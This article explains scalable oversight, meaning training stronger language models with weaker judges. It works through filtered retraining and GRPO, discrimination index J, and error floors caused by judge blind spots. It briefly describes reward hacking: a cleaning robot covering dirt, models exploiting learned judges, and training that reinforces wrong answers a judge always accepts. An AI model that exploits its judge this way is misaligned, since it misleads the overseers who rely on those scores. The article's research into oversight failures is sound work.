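# Training stronger AI models with weaker judges: when missed errors limit improvement

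## What does it mean for a weaker judge to train a stronger model?

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In the second, the model answers questions, a judge scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a person, another model or a program (papers often say "verifier"). Its verdict can differ from the ground truth, which is whether the answer is correct. When a judge accepts a wrong answer, training rewards the model for the mistake.

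The risk grows with the capability gap, meaning how much better the model is at the task than its judge. Researchers study this situation as "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has changed since 2016.

### From too little time to too little skill

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) first stated the problem, treating it as a shortage of time for evaluation. It imagines a robot that cleans offices, whose designers want to maximise something like the user's happiness after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. These signals track the real objective imperfectly, and a robot rewarded when no dirt is visible can earn that reward by covering the dirt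 up. The remedy the paper discusses at most length is to reveal the true reward on a small fraction of occasions and have the robot learn which of the quicker signals predict it, and under what conditions.

The judge in that story could recognise a clean office and lacked only the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervisors who lack skill. Its definition of scalable oversight concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the abilities a task requires, so extra time helps the supervisor less. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has violated.

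Experiments on this problem need someone who knows the right answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the weak supervisors succeeded. Bowman and colleagues met this requirement with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable performance out of the model without help from the experts, who check the outcome only at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model better than any expert, except that experts can still check their work.

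Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version of this design. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while they answered multiple-choice questions, either from the exam benchmark MMLU or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. On MMLU, the participants alone got 57% right, the model at its best 66%, and the participants with the model 75%. For the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% on MMLU and about 94% on the stories. The gains are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Each task had four participants, after the researchers excluded one per task who did better unaided than the model, and each condition had 100 questions. The experiment used answer keys in place of experts and did not retrain the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a superhuman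 model would not.

For training on such verdicts, the confidence figures matter more than the averages. With the assistant's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. Their combined vote reached the top of the confidence scale on 84 questions and was right on 81% of them. A stricter confidence threshold could not have removed the 19% that were wrong, because the scale went no higher. Bowman and colleagues describe participants accepting plausible but false claims on subjects where they had little means of checking.

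Later work often replaces the human non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper and faster to test. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) treats an oversight method as a way to produce a training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does the same, with a weaker judge labelling a stronger model's answer and the label becoming the reward. In one of Kenton and colleagues' set-ups, a single strong model chose an answer and argued for it while the weak judge asked questions. The judge was equally convinced whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts, but they warn that doing so would reinforce the strong model's mistakes as much as its correct answers. Such methods seem to remain experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to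 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Two training loops

How a missed error affects the model depends on how the training procedure uses the judge's verdict. Most of the relevant experiments use one of two procedures.

Filtered retraining is the simpler of them. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran it on competition mathematics and programming problems, as follows:

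1. The model writes many answers to each question, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. The judge gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
3. The developers discard the zeros and train on the rest, which makes answers of that kind more probable. Singh and colleagues started from the original model in every round, to keep it from drifting too far towards one task.
4. The retrained model writes new answers, and the loop begins again.

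Singh and colleagues found that gains shrank after a couple of rounds and suspected overfitting to a small set of training problems. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors have stopped the model's progress.

*STaR* (2022), an early version of the loop, reported two further limits. The model has to start above chance, because otherwise the filter has almost nothing good to keep. GPT-2, a small model, could not start improving even on arithmetic. A filter that checks only the final answer also lets through a lot of bad reasoning when a guess has a good chance of being right, as with yes-or-no questions. Whether accepting bad reasoning with a correct answer counts as the judge's error depends on whether the developers want correct answers or correct arguments.

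The other procedure is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then used it for its reasoning models, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in that case. The judge scores them all. The procedure then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

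advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It caps the size of each step and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy. Suppose the judge accepts 4 of the 16 answers. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the four accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73. If the judge accepts all 16 or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that an answer counts only relative to other answers to the same question.

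Filtering discards rejected answers, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* reports a comparison in which GRPO performed better. But mistaken rejections do more harm under GRPO, because it trains the model away from correct answers that filtering would only discard.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose judges that are hard to fool, either a rule that compares the final answer with a known one or a compiler with test cases. It avoided learned judges there because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. With rule-based judges, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most tasks have no such rule. *DeepSeekMath* warns that all the methods it discusses rely fully on the reward, although about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning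 steps.

### The arithmetic of one judge

Take 100 answers from a model and compare the judge's verdicts with the ground truth.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Four quantities describe this table:

- The model's error rate, q, is the share of its answers that are wrong: 40/100 = 0.40.
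- The judge's recognition rate, s, is the share of correct answers that it accepts: 54/60 = 0.90.
- The judge's miss rate, β, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 10/40 = 0.25. (In the GRPO papers β is the weight of the penalty for straying, an unrelated quantity.)
- The discrimination index, J, is the difference s − β = 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

J is the average score a judge gives correct answers minus the average score it gives wrong ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it to analyse GRPO with an unreliable judge. A perfect judge has J = 1. J is 0 for a judge that accepts everything, one that tosses a coin, or one that finds a lone adviser equally convincing whether the adviser is right or wrong. When J is negative, the judge gives wrong answers higher scores on average than correct ones.

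Accuracy is a worse guide. The judge in the table gives the right verdict on 84 answers out of 100. A judge that accepted every answer would be right on 60, and if the model were right 95% of the time, that judge would be right on 95 without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Real judges are often lenient but still useful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) puts weak program test suites in this class because they accept too much but still separate right from wrong on average, so J stays above zero.

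Filtered retraining would keep the 64 accepted answers, of which 10 are wrong. About 16% of the training data would then be wrong, compared with 40% of the model's own output, so the judge improves the data even though it is far from perfect. Any calculation of this kind applies only to a particular judge and set of answers, because s and β depend on both. *Rate or Fate?* notes that both rates may drift as training changes the model.

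### Recognising what one cannot produce

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which is the usual explanation for how a weak judge could reach J = 0.65 on answers it could not have written. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, someone who cannot write a sorting program can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order.

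Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace this computational advantage to the distinction between P and NP, roughly between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe these classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Language models can also be better at checking solutions than at producing them. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once, without learning to generate them.

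Factual questions are less favourable to a weaker judge. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, much as people recognise a name that they cannot recall. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Such a judge would consistently accept the outdated answer. A judge also cannot work out an obscure date that it never learned. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a stronger checker helps on open-ended factual questions, which fits the idea that the checker needs knowledge the answering model lacks. On multiple-choice questions, a same-sized checker from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one.

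Long arguments pose a different problem, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and compared grades from 20 models with those from experts. No model agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other. Even the experts gave identical marks, on a scale from 0 to 7, to only 58% of the solutions, so their grades are an imprecise standard. The missed errors can also follow a pattern. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports deeply flawed proofs that a grader accepted almost entirely, even though the grader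 was a copy of the model that wrote them and checking a proof should, in principle, be easier than writing one.

The judge is also limited in which claims about the company records it can easily check. If a model claims that page 212 documents an illegal payment, the judge can read that page. But no single page can confirm that the records contain no other violation, and checking that claim takes about as much work as the original task.

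For research, the advantage is mostly an assumption. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He would like to train an automated researcher on human evaluations of its work. He also grants that the field often has no ground truth and that it is hard to say what makes alignment research good. He may well be right about the advantage, but without ground truth nobody can fill in the table above for such a judge, so its β remains unknown.

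### Does the error rate still go to zero?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes three proposals for making better use of a weak judge. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Iterated amplification builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Weak-to-strong training trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one.

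What they might add depends on how far ordinary training gets without them. Suppose the judge misses some errors, so that β is above zero, and the developers run the loop repeatedly with the same judge. Does q still go to zero, or does it stop at an error floor, a level it does not fall below with further training against that judge?

β = 0.25 alone doesn't settle this, because two very different judges can have that value. One misses a random quarter of wrong answers on each reading, so if it accepts a wrong answer once, it has a three-in-four chance of rejecting it the next time. The other rejects the same thirty of the forty wrong answers every time and always accepts the remaining ten, its blind spot, perhaps because they share a flaw it cannot detect.

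## Can training reduce errors that the judge sometimes misses?

Training can reduce errors that the judge sometimes misses if the judge's mistakes are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. Repeated training then gives the judge more chances to reject a wrong answer it once accepted. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, because the mathematics assumes more training than the experiments used, and models that follow the training signal more closely.

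### One round of filtering

Suppose a model with error rate q answers a question many times and the judge reads each answer once. Of all the answers, a share qβ is wrong but accepted and a share (1 − q)s is correct and accepted. The error rate among the accepted answers is therefore

error after filtering = qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)s)

For the judge in the earlier example, with q = 0.40, β = 0.25 and s = 0.90, this comes to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.54), or 15.6%.

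The formula does not depend on the number of answers drawn. Drawing a thousand answers instead of ten makes the judge more likely to accept at least one, but the accepted answer is still wrong with probability 15.6%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows how this limits resampling, where a developer leaves the model unchanged and draws answers until the judge accepts one. More compute cannot make the result more accurate than accepted answers are on average. If a stronger model is more accurate than that on its first attempt, the weaker model cannot catch up by trying more often.

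They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. The original unit tests served as the judge, and much larger test suites for the same problems as the ground truth. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The formula explains at least part of this pattern, since a higher q leaves more errors after filtering by the same judge. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same dependence on q from Bayes' theorem.

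The formula applies to each question separately, and most of the errors that remain after filtering are on hard questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues split HumanEval into easy problems, where 87% of the model's programs were correct, and hard ones, where 13% were. The original tests accepted all of the correct programs and about a quarter of the wrong ones. At those rates, filtering cuts the error rate from 13% to 3.6% on easy problems, but only from 87% to 63% on hard ones. Easy problems get an accepted program within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly add accepted programs on hard problems, and many of those are wrong. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for each of the four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts.

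Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the same problem limits models trained on filtered answers. Their concern is justified for a single round, but retraining, unlike resampling, lowers q before the next round begins.

### Repeating the round

The effect of repetition is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. Write q′ for the error rate after filtering. Dividing the accepted wrong answers by the accepted correct ones gives

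q′ / (1 − q′) = (q / (1 − q)) × (β / s)

If the retrained model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data, q′ becomes its new error rate, and the next round multiplies the odds of an error by β/s again. In the example, β/s is about 0.28. Over three rounds, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.19, 0.051 and 0.014, which takes the error rate from 40% to 15.6%, 4.9% and 1.4%. Two more rounds bring it to about 0.1%. As long as s is larger than β, each round shrinks the odds by the same factor, so the error rate keeps falling toward zero.

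The developers could get the same result without retraining by keeping only the answers that the judge accepts in three separate readings. The judge would accept 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the wrong answers and 0.9³, or 73%, of the correct ones all three times, which again leaves an error rate of 1.4%. A round of retraining therefore works like one more reading, and it helps only if the judge can reach a different verdict on the same answer. Many real judges can't. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds a similar pattern in linear regression, where repeated retraining converges on the true values if the judge is unbiased but eventually stalls or gets worse if the judge is biased.

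The derivation also assumes that a model copies its training data perfectly, but real models change much less in one round of training. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, starting with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of held-out introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark on its first attempt. In every run, they retrained it on 1,300 of its own programs and the same set of reference solutions, but they varied the share of the 1,300 programs that were correct.

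| Correct share of the 1,300 programs | Gain on held-out problems (points) | Gain if strictly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gains are averages over 23 training runs and 470 problems. With perfect filtering, the derivation predicts a jump to 100% correct, at least on the training problems, whereas the model gained about seven points on new ones. The derivation also overestimates the harm from wrong examples. In a related test, training on programs that were all wrong but free of syntax errors left first-attempt accuracy almost unchanged (−0.10 points), though it reduced the share of problems that the model solved within eight attempts. So in one round of training, wrong examples seem mainly to have diluted the correct ones instead of teaching the model particular mistakes, possibly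 because the programs were wrong in many different ways and the model had no single mistake to copy.

Gains did build up over several rounds in a second experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games and kept the projects that launched without errors. On types of game absent from the training data, the share that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% before training to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% after the first, second and third rounds. They then repeated the first round with a laxer check that accepted 887 of 888 projects, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. The J of that check was close to zero, and the model's clean-launch rate after training was 8.6%, no better than before.

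### The same judge under GRPO

GRPO also learns from rejected answers, and *Rate or Fate?* shows that the outcome then depends on J instead of the ratio β/s. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group's average removes the part of the score that correct and wrong answers both receive, which leaves J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ. The judge in the example accepts 64% of all answers, so σ = √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 and the gap is 0.65/0.48, or about 1.35.

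How quickly this gap changes the model depends on q. Training learns from the contrast between correct and wrong answers, so it learns little when nearly all answers are of one kind. This contributes a factor of q(1 − q). A push of a given size also shifts the probabilities most when the model is undecided, which contributes the same factor again. With η for the learning rate, the share of wrong answers changes as

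dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q²(1 − q)²

Apart from J, every term on the right is positive or a fixed minus sign, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, q falls towards 0.
- If J is zero, q has no trend and only drifts by chance.
- If J is below zero, q rises towards 1, and further training makes the model worse.

The title refers to the first case, in which judge errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. *Rate or Fate?* estimates that a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. According to the equation, GRPO, like filtered retraining, cannot improve on a question that the model never answers correctly, because q stays at 1. If the judge rejects even a few correct answers, q eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so each halving of a small error rate doubles the total training time. Idealised filtered retraining needs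 the same number of rounds for every halving.

To test the equation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as ground truth and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. The model wrote eight programs per problem and trained for 1,410 steps. The researchers ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

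| Miss rate β | Recognition rate s | J | Validation problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the sign of J well. In the last row, performance collapsed even though the judge was only slightly worse than a coin toss. The researchers suspect that this was partly because answers grew too long and received a score of zero. The experiment provides much less evidence about where training would eventually lead. After 1,410 steps, even the model trained with the perfect judge failed on almost four in five problems, and the researchers leave open where the curves would have ended. The equation also describes performance on the training questions, while the table reports performance on new ones.

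### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The experiment ran without GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy of the model. With the penalty, some of the model's errors remain even when the judge's errors are random.

Suppose the developers maximise the average score minus λ times the distance from the starting model, where λ is the weight of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the judge's errors are random, every correct answer has the average score s and every wrong one β. The rescaling cancels when one divides wrong by correct, and the final odds of error are

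(q / (1 − q)) × exp(−J/λ)

where q is the starting error rate. At λ = 0.2 the judge in the example leaves an error rate of 2.5%, however long the training lasts. A perfect judge leaves 0.4%.

This is an error floor, but the developers can lower it without improving the judge. Halving λ to 0.1 lowers the floor from 2.5% to about 0.1%. Making the trained model the new reference copy and training once more at λ = 0.2 has the same effect, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor a second time. *Rate or Fate?* reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO, which uses rescaled scores and so follows a slightly different formula. With J above zero and any penalty, q settles between zero and its starting value. When J is negative, the penalty is useful because it stops the model from collapsing completely.

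### Does more compute close the gap?

If random errors only slow training down, enough extra compute should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubted this and tested it in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, flipped between 0% and 50% of the verdicts on correct and on wrong answers, and had the models make 8, 16 or 32 attempts at each question. More attempts helped at every noise level, and in a curve fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of attempts added about 3.4 points. But the gap between models trained with good and bad judges remained, and the researchers conclude that compute is a poor substitute for a better judge.

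These results count against the theory less than Mitsuhashi and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The theory describes what happens as the number of training steps keeps growing, whereas they varied the number of attempts per question and went through the questions only once. Training rewards did level off well before the end, which counts against the idea that the models just needed more training. However, they also ran each setting only once. In an additional test, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per question and 30% of verdicts flipped than with 4 attempts and a perfect judge, so more compute made up for a good deal of noise when compared with a run that used little compute.

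Extra compute also had limited value in filtered retraining. When Zhou and colleagues drew 32 programs per problem instead of 8, held-out accuracy rose by 1.62 points if the filter kept only programs that passed every test. It did not rise measurably if the filter kept only programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all of them. The second filter is an extreme case because it accepts no correct programs.

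In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much noise a model can tolerate within an ordinary training budget. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. Some methods correct the rewards for the known noise rate, but this study did not use such a correction. With up to 20% of verdicts flipped, the average result stayed within one point of the result with clean verdicts. With 30% flipped it was about two points lower, and with 40% it dropped sharply. When a judge errs at the same rate p on correct and incorrect answers, J = 1 − 2p, so these rates correspond to J = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The measurements are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean result to 1.8 above it, and Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

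Their noise was also unusually mild, because they usually flipped every verdict in a group of answers together. This reverses every advantage in the group, so if a fraction p of groups is flipped, the training signal on average keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2p of its size. When they instead flipped 10% of the answers' results independently, the final score was 0.863 (from only two runs), compared with 0.883 for whole-group flips at the same rate and 0.884 for clean verdicts. J was the same for both kinds of noise, so J alone probably does not determine how much a limited training run improves the model.

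Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem was used in training, so their results do not extend to blind spots. They also tried two language models as judges, once each. The model they trained reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with clean verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Random errors with J above zero should not cause this decline, so the smaller judge's mistakes probably followed a pattern, although the experiment cannot show what that pattern was.

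### Are wrong acceptances worse than wrong rejections?

Studies disagree about whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections do more harm. At J = 0.3, the Python experiment in *Rate or Fate?* gave a worse result when all the judge's mistakes were wrong acceptances (14.6%, compared with 16.0%). *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found wrong acceptances more harmful. Under GRPO, accepting 10% of wrong answers cut a model's average benchmark score from 48.4 to 46.8, while rejecting 10% of correct answers cut it to 47.8. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that wrong rejections hurt more.

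Part of the explanation is the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues compared wrong acceptances with wrong rejections in filtered retraining, keeping the number of training examples fixed. Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong programs lowered performance by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs and filling their places from the remaining ones lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The odds formula predicts this, because a judge that accepts no wrong answers has β/s = 0 whatever the value of s. But if the judge also accepts some wrong answers, wrong rejections increase the error rate. In the running example, halving s to 0.45 raises the error rate after one round from 15.6% to 27%.

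Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with GRPO, which trains the model away from correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge either wrongly rejected 25% of correct programs or wrongly accepted 25% of incorrect ones, so J was equal in both cases. With a perfect judge, 48.8% of the groups gave the model no training signal because every program in the group got the same score. Wrong rejections reduced that share to 14.1%. The model therefore received more training signal than with a perfect judge, but some of it trained the model away from correct programs. Of the programs it wrote during training, 61% were correct, compared with 70% under a perfect judge. On held-out problems, the model trained with wrong rejections scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with wrong acceptances, but the confidence interval includes zero.

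This doesn't explain why studies that all use GRPO disagree with each other. The GRPO equation suggests that the harm from each type of mistake depends on how good the model already is. Take two judges with J = 0.3. One makes only wrong rejections (s = 0.3, β = 0) and the other only wrong acceptances (s = 1, β = 0.7). When q = 0.87, roughly where the model in the Python experiment began, J/σ is 0.68 for the first judge and 1.55 for the second, so learning is less than half as fast with wrong rejections as with wrong acceptances. At q = 0.2 the values are 1.26 and 0.70, and wrong acceptances do more harm. The two judges are equally useful at q = 0.5. The order changes because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. A strict judge accepts very little from a weak model, so GRPO gives those few acceptances great weight. A lenient judge rejects very little from a strong model, so the few rejections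 get the weight instead.

The curves that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results are consistent with this explanation, although the researchers describe wrong rejections as the worse mistake. With a perfect judge, the fitted accuracy of their larger model is between 61% and 68%, and rejecting half of the correct answers leaves it about two points lower than accepting half of the wrong ones. Their smaller model reaches only 40% to 53% with a perfect judge, and accepting half of the wrong answers leaves it about four points lower than rejecting half of the correct ones. These curves rest on single runs, and the one for the larger model predicts that a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers would train it better than a perfect judge, a result the researchers treat with caution. *The Illusion of Diversity* provides little further evidence, because its model scores about 48%, close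 to the point where the equation predicts no difference. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone varies the model's starting error rate and holds everything else fixed.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but their design could not separate the effects of accepting wrong answers from those of rejecting correct ones. For each group of answers, they randomly decided whether to flip the scores of all the correct answers, and separately whether to flip the scores of all the wrong ones. If they flipped only one set, every answer in the group received the same score, so the model learned nothing from the group, whichever mistake the judge had made.

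## When does an error floor remain, and how high is it?

An error floor remains when the judge accepts some wrong answer at least as often as it accepts the correct ones. The miss rate β is an average over all wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether such an answer exists. Two judges with the same β and s can therefore lead to opposite results, with one training a model towards an error rate of 0% and the other towards 100%.

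### What repeated filtering selects for

For a single question, give every possible answer its own acceptance rate a, the probability that the judge accepts that answer on one reading. β is then the average of a over the model's wrong answers, and s is the average over its correct ones. Filtering multiplies each answer's share of the data by a and rescales the shares so that they add up to one. If the retrained model reproduces the filtered mix, the next round multiplies by a again. After t rounds,

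probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × a^t

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Small differences in a compound. If the judge accepts one answer 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, the ratio between their probabilities grows by a factor of 1.125 per round, or about 10.5 over twenty rounds. In the long run, only the answers with the highest a keep any probability, out of those that the starting model could produce at all. If these are correct, the model gets the question right. If they are wrong, it gets the question wrong, even if it usually got it right before training. If several answers tie for the highest a, they keep their starting proportions.

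Random judge errors are the special case in which every correct answer has a = s and every wrong answer has a = β. The odds of an error after t rounds are then (q / (1 − q)) × (β/s)^t, which is the formula for repeated filtering derived earlier. When J is above zero, the answers the judge is most likely to accept are all correct.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published version of this result. It studies image generators that show users several candidates and then train on the images users pick. A user picks an image with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a score for how much people like it. With very many candidates per choice, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r and rescales, which is the rule above with a = e^r. The paper proves that the model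 ends up producing only the highest-scoring images that it could produce at the start, in their original proportions. Offering only a few candidates slows this down, because with K candidates no image's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce any mix of images exactly, which real models can't, so the result is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

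In each round, the average acceptance rate of the model's answers rises by the variance of a divided by the current average of a. Because the acceptance rate can never fall, anyone monitoring the loop can't use its direction to tell whether the error rate is falling or rising.

### Two judges with the same measured rates

The judge in the running example (β = 0.25, s = 0.90) makes random errors. Suppose developers replace it with a judge that always accepts one fixed quarter of the wrong answers and never accepts the rest. The new judge still accepts each correct answer 90% of the time, so a test on the starting model would measure the same β and s.

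The first round removes thirty of the forty wrong answers and leaves an error rate of 15.6%, the same as with random errors. But the surviving wrong answers all have a = 1, while the correct answers have a = 0.9, so further rounds raise the error rate, first to 17.1% and then to 18.6%. The table adds two variations with the same initial β and s.

| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Correct answers the judge accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
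|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, 25% of the time | Any, 90% of the time | 40% | 15.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| A fixed 31.25%, 80% of the time | Any, 90% of the time | 40% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 0% |
| A fixed 25%, every time | A fixed 90%, every time | 40% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| A fixed 25%, every time | Any, 90% of the time | 40% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 32.3% | 100% |

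This is consistent with the rule in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of J sets the direction of learning. In the bottom row, J is 0.65 for the starting model. After one round, all the model's remaining errors lie in the blind spot, so β is 1 and J is −0.10. Developers who measured J only before training would expect steady progress. If they watched the acceptance rate, they would see it go from 64% to 91.6%, 91.7% and 91.9% while the error rate rose.

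However, the error rate rises slowly, reaching 50% only after about 17 rounds. Developers usually run far fewer rounds of filtered retraining, so they would probably see a plateau near 16–19% and stop. GRPO runs can last for more than a thousand steps, and they should favour the same answers, because an answer becomes more likely when its average score (a) exceeds the average of its group. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that a pattern ruined training when the judge always rewarded it but only delayed training when the judge rewarded it 80% of the time. The second row of the table predicts this kind of difference.

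Program tests and answer-matching rules usually give the same verdict every time, which puts them in the third row. *Checking the Checkers* describes a math checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. If the right answer is 12,000, the checker also accepts 12,001, so both have a = 1. Filtered retraining would remove all other answers in one round and keep these two in their starting proportions in every later round. By contrast, *Rate or Fate?* shows that GRPO converges on whichever of several equally good correct answers was most common at the start. The update depends only on the scores, so the same should hold when one of the tied answers is wrong. The model would then end up always answering 12,000 or always answering 12,001, whichever it gave more often at the start.

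### From one question to many

Over a set of questions, the floor is the share of questions whose most accepted answer is wrong, with ties counted in proportion. β does not determine that share either. For example, with 100 questions and the judge in the bottom row of the table, if one in ten of the model's answers to every question falls into the blind spot, the model eventually gets all 100 questions wrong. If the same number of blind-spot answers is concentrated on twenty questions, where they make up half of the model's answers, the model eventually gets only those twenty wrong, and the floor is 20%. Both cases start with q = 0.40 and β = 0.25.

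A low β does not guarantee a low error floor. Suppose the only wrong answer that the judge accepts makes up 0.1% of the model's answers to a question, so that β is 0.25%. If the judge always accepts that answer and accepts correct ones 90% of the time, the wrong answer still overtakes the correct ones after about 61 rounds. Its starting probability affects only how long this takes. In practice, though, few loops run for 61 rounds, and a model that writes a few dozen answers per round might never produce the rare one. *Checking the Checkers* therefore calls a wrong acceptance exploitable only if the model produces what triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. The survey also reports a theoretical result that the accuracy an imperfect judge can ultimately deliver depends on how it performs when it accepts almost no wrong answers, which cannot be predicted from measurements that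 use few resources.

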